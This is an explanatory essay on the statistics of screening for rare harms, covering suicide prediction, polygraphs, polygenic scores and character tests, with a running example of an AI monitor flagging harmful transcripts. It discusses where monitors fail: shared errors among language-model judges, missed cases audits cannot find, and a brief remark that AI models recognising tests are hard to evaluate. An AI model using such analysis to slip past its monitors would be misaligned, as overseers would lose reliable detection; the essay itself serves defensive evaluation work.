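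On Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of graded work, three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The two-stage systems often saved money, but because of these shared errors they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable opinions. Where several people had graded the items, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 that Jev got wrong with most confidence.

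### Repeating a measurement or adding a different kind

Screeners often try to improve a weak measure by repeating it. Averaging the readings reduces error that varies from one reading to the next, such as a rise in a patient's blood pressure after climbing stairs. It does not reduce error that recurs whenever the same case is measured, as when a monitor repeatedly misclassifies the same harmless crime story.

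The formula for correlated errors applies here if c is the correlation between repeated readings of one case. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, estimated this correlation for seven open language models, which judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one. On the main test set, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgments therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and more repetitions could not have raised this above 2. Across all the conditions they tested, the median correlation was about 0.7.

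If the errors in repeated readings by the monitor in the running example had that correlation, averaging ten readings would raise its sensitivity from 40% to 54% at the same 1% false-positive rate. Averaging unlimited readings would raise it to only 56%. Combining a single reading with one different measure, equally strong and with independent errors, would raise it to 73%.

Rewording a question to a language model is more like repeating a measure than adding a new one. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the effective number of judges stayed at about 2.2 out of nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. A new measure helps if its errors have different causes, which a different name or supplier doesn't guarantee. For AI monitors, adding such a measure might mean reading the system's actions as well as its words.

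Screening for early type 1 diabetes shows how a programme can choose each stage to remove a particular error. Antibodies appear in the blood years before symptoms, and children with two or more of the main types almost always become diabetic by adulthood. But early disease is so rare that most positive results from a single test, even a good one, would be false, as Bonifacio and Ziegler (2025) calculate in *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*.

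Their programme in Bavaria starts with an inexpensive test that rules out over 98% of blood samples. The laboratory then checks the positive samples with a test of a different design, because false positives at this stage tend to come from quirks of the first test and would probably recur if it were repeated. Children who still have at least two antibodies give a second blood sample, which catches mistakes in handling the first. Of 203,354 children aged 2 to 11, the programme diagnosed 569, or 0.28%. Other researchers have questioned whether the second type of test is necessary, but Bonifacio and Ziegler defend it as a precaution while screening is still new.

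## What screening people for rare outcomes has shown

The Bavarian diabetes programme can check a flag with another blood test. Programmes that screen people for suicide risk, disloyalty or future heart disease usually can't, because the outcome hasn't happened yet or the person is hiding it. They have to act on a weak score, so their value depends heavily on what they do to the people they flag.

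### Suicide prediction and REACH VET

In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models from five countries. Most had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or higher, which is usually considered good, but their precision in predicting deaths was 1% or less. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites critics who conclude from such figures that these models have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good.

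The largest test of that conclusion is REACH VET, a programme run by the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Each month, a statistical model estimates every patient's risk of suicide from 61 variables in the medical record, including diagnoses, medications, hospital visits and earlier suicide attempts. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator notifies each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts them and may offer more support, such as a written plan for coping with a crisis.

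The REACH VET model was built to identify a small group of patients at high risk of suicide. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) recount in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that, during development, patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the model to patient records from five months of 2018 and counted deaths in the following 30 days.

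| Monthly average | Suicide deaths | Suicide attempts or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 6.28 million patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Among the 6,276 flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Sensitivity | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Rate in flagged patients relative to the rest | 19 times | 170 times |

The flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others, yet more than 98% of the deaths occurred among patients the model had not flagged. In the two-curve model, a score with a separation of 1 would do about as well, catching 1.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision was low partly because of the cut-off and the short follow-up. With 179 deaths a month, even a perfect model that flagged 6,276 people would have a precision of at most about 2.8%.

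The model predicts suicide attempts much better than suicide deaths, although its developers trained it only on deaths. This may be partly because its variables include earlier attempts. Many of the people it flags who do not die by suicide are therefore still in serious trouble.

Whether a precision of 0.054% is too low depends on the cost of the response. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a reply to the critics, describes an economic evaluation of suicide prediction in US primary care. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a model whose flags led to a safety plan and telephone calls would be cost-effective if its precision for deaths was at least 0.07%. If the flags led to cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the required precision would be 0.2%. A score with a separation of 1 would have a precision of about 0.18% at that cut-off if it predicted deaths over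 a year at the VA's rate of 34 per 100,000, which would justify the calls but not quite the therapy. The calculation relies on the response preventing suicides, which the VA's own evaluations have not been able to confirm.

### What happened to the flagged veterans

The programme is hard to evaluate because patients tend to enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time, and many would improve without help. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared changes in four groups. The first two were the patients flagged in 2017 and 2018 and the patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. The other two were the corresponding groups from before the programme existed, which they found by running the model on records from 2014 and 2015.

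The share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it, but most of this fall can't be attributed to the programme. Among patients just below the cut-off, the share fell by 4 points, 6 points less than among flagged patients. In the earlier period, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme was therefore associated with an additional fall of 2 points, or 5 points after adjustment for age and sex.

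Flagged patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan. The results are encouraging, but the size of the effect on attempts is uncertain. The estimate more than doubled after adjustment for only two characteristics, and the groups' trends before the flag still differed slightly.

The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, repeated the analysis of deaths with more patients and a longer follow-up. Compared with the rate predicted from the earlier period, the suicide rate in the flagged group was 18% higher after six months, 25% higher after a year and 8% lower after two years. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two-year result is compatible with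 anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year, but they had only about 250,000.

So the programme may save some lives that the evaluations can't detect, but at its present cut-off it can't greatly reduce the total number of suicides. Even if it halved the risk of everyone it flagged, it would prevent fewer than two of the 179 deaths each month, counting only deaths within 30 days of a flag. This is an extreme case of Rose's objection to high-risk strategies. Lowering the cut-off to flag 1% of patients would raise sensitivity to about 9% in the two-curve model, but clinicians would have to review about 63,000 patients a month.

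Low precision has not stopped facility staff from responding to the flags, even though *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns of "alarm fatigue". McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that staff evaluated the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021. The cut-off fixes the number of flags, and each facility receives only a few dozen a month. This may be why staff have not learned to ignore mostly false alarms, as Axelsson feared people would.

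### The revised model

In 2024, The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* reported on an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organization that covers women. The investigation found that the model gave priority to white men and did not account for a history of sexual violence, which affects a far greater share of women veterans than of men. The VA had considered military sexual trauma as a variable but left it out. Omitting a risk factor that is common in one group can lower the model's sensitivity in that group, even if its overall performance hardly changes.

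The VA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk* says the new model uses 650 variables and data from more than 7 million veterans. It also says the model finds more cases and concentrates risk further than the previous version, and performs equitably across demographic groups.

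More variables may not improve prediction much. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a simple model of suicide attempts among mental health clinic patients with an elaborate combination of models. With the cut-off at the 99th percentile, the combination raised sensitivity from 16.0% to 18.2% and precision from 10.4% to 11.1%. Both published evaluations of outcomes cover the first version of REACH VET, so it is unknown whether the second will prevent more attempts or deaths.

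### Polygraph screening of employees

Wrongly flagging someone in REACH VET leads to an unnecessary offer of help, but in employee screening it can end a career. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes them. Some US agencies use it to look for spies among their staff. The National Research Council examined this practice in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The report's best-known calculation uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90 and compares two cut-offs.

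| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that an employee who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The lenient cut-off is set low, so many people fail the test. It identifies most of the spies but also puts 1,598 loyal employees under suspicion. With the strict cut-off, nearly all loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The Council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening in federal agencies.

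Whether such screening is justified depends on what happens to the people who fail, as well as on the figures. At the lenient cut-off, an agency would investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy it found. Because a spy can do enormous damage, this might be worthwhile by the cost rule if the investigations were discreet and could tell spies from loyal staff. It would be indefensible if everyone who failed lost their security clearance.

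The stronger objection is that the real test is probably less accurate than the calculation assumes. In nearly all the studies the Council reviewed, examiners asked about a specific event, such as a staged theft. Screening questions are vaguer because the examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened, and the Council judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate. It also worried that people could learn countermeasures, such as controlling their breathing or secretly causing themselves pain during the comparison questions, and that serious spies had the most reason to learn them.

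Agencies also value the polygraph because it may deter spies and prompt confessions, even if the recordings reveal little. The Council accepted that this was possible but found little scientific evidence of how large these benefits are. It weighed them against the danger of overconfidence, which is greatest at the strict cut-off. Passing at that cut-off lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245, so an agency that relaxed its other precautions because of a pass could end up less safe. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

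### The dispute over polygenic scores

Nobody can fake a polygenic score of the kind that Hingorani and colleagues tested. The dispute about these scores is over what counts as success. In *Genome-wide polygenic scores for common diseases identify individuals with risk equivalent to monogenic mutations*, Khera, Chaffin and colleagues (2018) calculated scores for 288,978 people in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The 8% with the highest scores for coronary artery disease had three times everyone else's odds of having it. Some rare single-gene mutations raise the risk about as much, and doctors already look for and treat people who have them. The high-score group was about 20 times as large as the group with such mutations.

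Wald and Old (2019) replied in *The illusion of polygenic disease risk prediction*. They applied Wald's earlier argument about risk factors to polygenic scores and said researchers should report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Hingorani and colleagues later did so and found the low detection rates described above.

Both sides can be right about the same score, because Khera and colleagues measure how much risk a flagged person faces, while Wald and Old measure how much of the disease a screening programme would find. About 3% of the people in Khera's sample had coronary artery disease. If the top 8% had three times the odds of the rest, that group must have contained about 20% of the cases, and about 7% of its members had the disease. In the two-curve model, this corresponds to a separation of 0.58 and a detection rate of 14% at a 5% false-positive rate, close to the 12%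 that Hingorani and colleagues found.

A doctor deciding whether to offer someone a statin needs the first kind of measure, preferably as an absolute risk. Doctors treat people with a dangerous mutation even though such people account for few of all heart attacks. A health service deciding whether to genotype an entire population needs the second kind, and also needs to know the cost and what it could achieve using age and blood pressure alone. The phrase "equivalent to monogenic mutations" is useful only for the doctor's decision, and only in part, since threefold odds add little absolute risk for a person whose risk is very low to begin with.

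Khera's group has since improved the score by combining genetic data on several ancestries and related conditions (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score improves risk prediction for coronary artery disease*). They reported that 20% of people of European ancestry had at least three times the risk of people in the middle fifth of scores, whereas the earlier comparison was with everyone else. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 2.14 times the odds of existing disease and 1.73 times the rate of new disease. In the two-curve model, these figures correspond to detection rates of about 19% and 14% at a 5% false-positive rate. The better score puts more people in the high-risk group but still misses most future cases, so Wald and Old's objection still applies.

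There is more encouraging evidence that telling people their scores can change their treatment. *Incorporating a Genetic Risk Score Into Coronary Heart Disease Risk Estimates* (Kullo, Jouni and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 203 people at moderate risk of heart disease. The researchers told half of them their genetic risk as well as their ordinary risk. Six months later, 39% of this group were taking statins, compared with 22% of the others, and the group's LDL cholesterol was about 9% lower. The trial was too small and short to show whether telling people their genetic risk prevented heart attacks.

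### Testing candidates for dangerous character

The fourth case is still a proposal, with no agreed measure or cut-off and no results. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people with highly psychopathic, sadistic, narcissistic or manipulative personalities have caused some of history's worst catastrophes, citing Hitler, Stalin and Mao as the main examples. They want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of these traits so that institutions could screen candidates for powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive.

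Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder are not especially rare. *What is malevolence?* estimates that each affects at least about 2% of people. It suggests that they may be more common among the powerful, because people with these traits may be more motivated to seek power and better at keeping it. It also points out that the traits form a continuum and that any cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Presumably far fewer people would commit atrocities if they gained power than meet the criteria for a diagnosis, and a test validated on the diagnosis may not identify that smaller group.

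Suppose a test has a separation of 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 2% of candidates have the traits. It would catch about 26% of those candidates, but about nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have the traits. The test might still be worth using, because organizations already judge character informally, through interviews and references, and even a noisy test might improve on this. Its result could be one piece of evidence among several instead of a bar to appointment. Turning down a candidate is also easier than removing someone who already holds power. Althaus and Baumann compare such tests to security clearances, which involve interviews with former spouses and colleagues and a review of psychiatric records. People accept these intrusions only for highly sensitive posts.

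The main practical objection is that measures that are harder to fake tend to be noisier. Questionnaires are easy to fake, but their answers contain enough real information that they can predict an individual's behaviour better than subtler tests, despite their bias. Personality and personnel psychologists have worked on this problem for decades without finding an easy solution, though they have tried methods such as making people choose between equally flattering statements. Collecting better evidence, perhaps by searching everything a candidate has written online, might require an unacceptable invasion of privacy.

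One reply is that an institution filling only a few posts could afford tests that would be far too expensive for ordinary hiring, such as brain recordings, measurements of how the pupils react to distressing images, or covert integrity tests like those some police forces use on their officers. Each physiological measure has shown only small effects so far, so the hope is to combine several whose errors are unrelated. But nobody has shown that their errors are unrelated, or that the small effects found in research volunteers would hold among candidates for high office.

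Former colleagues might give a better picture of a candidate's character than any test, but Althaus and Baumann warn that a manipulative person may have charmed, bribed or deceived them. Colleagues may also be afraid to criticize a powerful person who could identify them, which makes their reports least reliable in the cases that matter most. Governments could misuse even an accurate test, for instance by falsely branding their opponents as psychopaths.

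### How faking protects the most dangerous people

Faking makes a test less accurate mainly when the people it is meant to find fake more than everyone else, because this brings the two groups' scores closer together. If every candidate faked equally, all the scores would fall by the same amount, and the screener could lower the cut-off to match.

In the next table, only the harmful candidates fake. The table starts with a good test (a separation of 2 and a false-positive rate of 5%) and a base rate of 2%.

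| Fall in harmful candidates' scores (standard deviations) | Remaining separation | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 64% | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At a fall of two standard deviations, the test is no better than picking people at random. At a fall of three, flagged candidates are safer on average than unflagged ones, so rejecting them raises the average risk among those accepted. The test flags 5% of harmless people throughout, so a screener who checked only this false-positive rate would not notice the failure.

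The ability to fake also varies among harmful people. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous of them have the self-control, intelligence and charm to avoid detection, while those who receive a diagnosis are often impulsive people who have already got into trouble. If half of the harmful candidates don't fake and the other half lower their scores by three standard deviations, overall sensitivity is 32%, but more than 99% of the harmful candidates the test catches are ones who didn't fake. Researchers who validated the test on prisoners or patients, or on volunteers with nothing to lose by answering honestly, would miss this problem.

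The choice between a questionnaire and a noisier test therefore depends on how much separation each keeps when the results have consequences for the people tested. For low-stakes research, the questionnaire with a separation of 2 is clearly better. But if high-risk candidates can lower their questionnaire scores by two standard deviations, a test with a separation of 1 that they can't influence would catch five times as many of them as the questionnaire.

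People can conceal their risk without malice. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in VA care occurred among patients who had screened negative on a question about suicidal thoughts. Some may have hidden such thoughts, and others may not have had any when asked. REACH VET has the advantage of using medical records, which are harder for a patient to manipulate, although its sensitivity is lower at the very high cut-off it uses. Testing AI models is similarly difficult when they recognise that they are being tested.

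### What makes a weak screen defensible

REACH VET has the lowest precision of the four cases and is probably the easiest to defend. A wrongly flagged veteran gets a review of care and an offer of contact, and many of those veterans need help anyway. Patients have little reason to defeat the model, and those it doesn't flag can still get all the usual care. But the VA has yet to show that the extra attention prevents deaths. A polygenic score can meet the same conditions if it prompts a discussion about a cheap, safe drug whose benefits are already known, but the case for testing everyone is much weaker.

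Polygraph screening is hardest to defend when people lose jobs for failing or are cleared just for passing. Both uses require far more accuracy than the test has, and the people it is most important to catch have the strongest motive to beat it. A test for malevolent traits would have the same problems if failing it automatically barred candidates. It would be more defensible as a reason to examine someone's record more closely, provided the institution investigated what the candidate had done and examined candidates who passed just as closely.

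## Measuring error rates and prevalence when true cases are rare

Harris and colleagues could calculate REACH VET's sensitivity because suicides become known whether or not the model flagged the patient. Most screeners have no such record of the cases they missed. A spy who passes a polygraph test usually remains undetected, as does a harmful transcript that a monitor misses. Precision and the best cut-off depend on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, measuring those three quantities can take far more labelled cases than a screener is likely to have.

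### What a test without errors proves

A monitor that flags none of n harmless transcripts could still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of no flags is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*: if an event has not happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule for n above 30 and ask surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero.

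To confirm that a false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a single false flag. Even a monitor with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 26% chance of failing this test by producing at least one false flag. With exactly one false flag, the developer would need about 47,000 transcripts in total to support the same claim.

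The rule also applies to misses. To show that a monitor catches at least 99% of harmful transcripts, evaluators need it to catch 300 out of 300. At a base rate of 0.01%, finding 300 would mean searching about three million transcripts. Developers can write harmful examples instead, but a sensitivity measured on invented cases may not hold for real ones.

A small uncertainty in the false-positive rate can leave precision almost unknown. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new, and all 13,000 babies screened before Casey had tested negative. If the false-positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability was 1.7%.

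One of the three, Casey's father, wanted a single number. They started from a prior estimate that the false-positive rate was about 1 in 1,000, based on what they knew of the test and on talks with its developers. The 13,000 negative results lowered that estimate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. But the answer depends heavily on the prior, and two other priors they tried imply chances of about 0.9% and 11%. Casey turned out to be healthy.

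### Why reviewing the flags doesn't reveal sensitivity

If reviewers read all 10,039 transcripts that the monitor in the running example flags, they find 40 harmful ones and learn the monitor's precision. They also learn its false-positive rate on the full million transcripts almost exactly, because nearly all of those transcripts are harmless. But they learn nothing about the 60 harmful transcripts that the monitor missed, so sensitivity calculated only from the transcripts they read would be 100%.

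This is an extreme case of *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks that the result is correct. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a milder example with 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
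| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to all patients with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy.

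The corrected sensitivity also depends on very few patients. With two cancers among the 40 normal scans, it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their results verified. The corrected AUC varied about as much as it would in a fully verified study of 100 people.

Correcting for verification bias changed estimates of the PSA test's accuracy for prostate cancer, because men usually had a biopsy only if their PSA was above 4. HospiMedica's *Study Finds PSA Test May Miss Most Prostate Cancers* (2003) describes an analysis of 6,691 screened men, of whom 705 had biopsies. The corrected estimate was that the usual cut-off might miss 82% of cancers in men under 60. This analysis was also sensitive to single cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one more cancer among the younger men with very low PSA would have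 lowered the corrected AUC for that age group from 0.86 to 0.78.

People who use language models to label data can make the same mistake by checking only precision. *Who Is the Regression About* (2026) examines a model that labelled job postings as remote or not for a pay comparison. Its precision was about 95% when checked against the text of the postings, and its false-positive rate was below 1%. Neither figure shows how many remote postings the model missed, or whether the missed postings differed in pay from the ones it found.

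### How large an audit of unflagged cases must be

To measure sensitivity, someone has to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. In the running example, there are 989,961 of these and 60 are harmful, or about 1 in 16,500. The next table shows what a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would reveal. The last two columns apply the rule of three to an audit that finds no harmful transcripts.

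| Unflagged transcripts read | Harmful ones expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit on misses if none found | Lower limit on sensitivity if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 94% | 2,970 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 54% | 297 | 12% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 4% | 59 | 40% |

An audit of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would probably find no harmful ones, and that result would reveal little about how many the monitor had missed. An audit of 10,000 would give unstable estimates. If reviewers found one harmful transcript, they would estimate that the monitor had missed 99 and had a sensitivity of 29%. If they found two, the estimated sensitivity would be 17%. To estimate the number of misses with a standard error of 20%, they would have to read about 290,000 unflagged transcripts. At $10 each, that would cost $2.9 million, compared with about $100,000 for reading all the flagged transcripts.

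*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets two conditions for such audits to give guaranteed limits: the screener must fix the monitor and the cut-off before looking at the audit's labels, and the labels must be correct. The second condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. Among 50,000 transcripts, a reviewer who misjudges 1 in 1,000 harmless ones would wrongly flag about 50 of them, alongside three real cases. Rereading those 53 more carefully would remove most of the error with little extra work.

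### Working back from the flag rate to the base rate

Sometimes the aim is to learn how common the harm is, and the flags are only a means to that. The share of all cases that the monitor flags combines true and false flags:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

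base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, this is (1.0039% − 1%)/(40% − 1%) = 0.01%, which is correct. But the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. The next table shows what happens if the screener's estimate of the false-positive rate is off by 0.1 percentage points.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated base rate | Estimated harmful transcripts |
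|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.27% | 2,657 |
| 1.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1.1% | −0.25% | −2,470 |

The estimate is either 27 times too high or negative. If 10% of transcripts were harmful, the same slips would change the estimate only to 10.2% or 9.8%.

More labelled data can't realistically solve this problem. The screener would have to measure the false-positive rate on about 26 million harmless transcripts to bring the standard error due to this source down to half the true base rate. Even perfect knowledge of both error rates would not be enough, because the number of false flags in a million transcripts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, which is more than the 40 true flags. That variation alone gives the estimated base rate a standard error of 0.026%, more than twice the true base rate.

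*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a less extreme case from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94% and its false-positive rate at about 3% (one of 32 people without HIV). The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from those 32 people. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among them and below zero with two.

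Balayla (2024), in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, notes that the corrected prevalence estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. This happened for three of the four corrected values in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether recommended films were in a catalogue and estimated the false-positive rate from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which avoids an impossible number, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that the harm is absent.

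*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models' answers, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. This makes sense when measuring something common, such as correct answers. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. The corrected estimate's variance grows as the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate narrows.

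A screener who can review the flags has a better option for rare harm:

base rate = flag rate × precision / sensitivity

The review removes the false flags, so the false-positive rate no longer affects the estimate. In the running example, dividing 40 confirmed cases by a sensitivity of 40% gives 100 harmful transcripts. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity used. Using 91% or 31%, which Feng and colleagues found for familiar and unfamiliar harms, would give 44 or 129. Both are far closer to the true number than 2,657.

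Neither formula changes the answer much when the harm is common and the detector is good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 add-on packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% for a security vulnerability. Their scanner had 86.7% precision and 82.5% sensitivity on packages they had checked by hand. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 27% of the packages are vulnerable.

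### When the automated check reports nothing

The correction can also fail because of missing flags. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. The gate reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but a human reviewer who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with cart contents or order confirmation.

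When the gate flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen correction is zero or negative, whatever the false-positive rate, so no correction could recover the 23 defects. If the gate's sensitivity were known to be 20%, the rule of three would still put the defect rate at no more than about 15% of conversations, even with no flags. But establishing that sensitivity would take human review, and the gate caught none of the 23 defects in this batch.

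The judge had often detected the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a defect in the cart or the confirmation step. Because it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, it marked 113 of the 114 as brand voice failures. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Using the judge's notes in the gate would therefore have helped more than any statistical adjustment.

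The exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations themselves and included many long, complicated ones, which the gate handles worst. A single analyst produced the count of 23. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, which suggests that human review undercounts too.

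### Sampling high scores more often

With random sampling, most labels go to cases that are obviously harmless. A screener can instead sample high-scoring cases more often and weight the results to correct for it. If one transcript has a 1 in 2 chance of selection and another has a 1 in 200 chance, the first counts as 2 transcripts in the estimate and the second as 200. The estimate stays right on average even if the score is poor, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the screener knows that chance.

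Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has used this method daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

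The small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection, and items without a score receive a typical one. A language model then labels each sampled item, and the system estimates prevalence as:

sum of (views × label / chance of selection) / sum of (views / chance of selection)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk scores affect only which items the system samples, so Pinterest can change its enforcement models without changing what the estimate measures.

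In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates. Dobi and colleagues therefore also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. With 10,000 labels, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. When they made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval became up to 63% wider.

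Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the simulation used the fourth power of the score, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself. A few low-scoring violations were so unlikely to be selected that each one drawn counted for a very large number of items.

The same effect appears in the running example, where 100 of the million transcripts are harmful. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 transcripts and the two-curve model holds.

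| How the chance of selection varies | Harmful transcripts found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all transcripts | 1 | 99 |
| Proportional to the square root of the risk | 9 | 58 |
| Proportional to the risk | 26 | 96 |

Sampling in proportion to risk finds far more harmful transcripts than the other methods, which makes it the better choice for collecting examples to study, but it estimates their total hardly better than random sampling does. Sampling in proportion to the square root of risk is better for estimating how common the harm is, because it gives the smallest standard error. Even so, an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 58 is rough, and reducing the error to 20 would take about 70,000 readings, compared with 200,000 for a random sample.

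### Errors in the labels

Reweighting corrects for how the cases were chosen but not for mistakes in labelling them. The language model that labels the sample is an imperfect test, so the Rogan-Gladen problem applies here too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, about half of its positive labels are false. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured prevalence would be 90% too high. At the running example's base rate of 0.01%, the same labeller would produce an estimate about 11 times the true prevalence. Missed violations matter much less, since a sensitivity of 90% can lower the estimate by only a tenth.

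For this reason, Pinterest tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. Before launching a measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Measuring such a small rate requires many items confirmed to be harmless.

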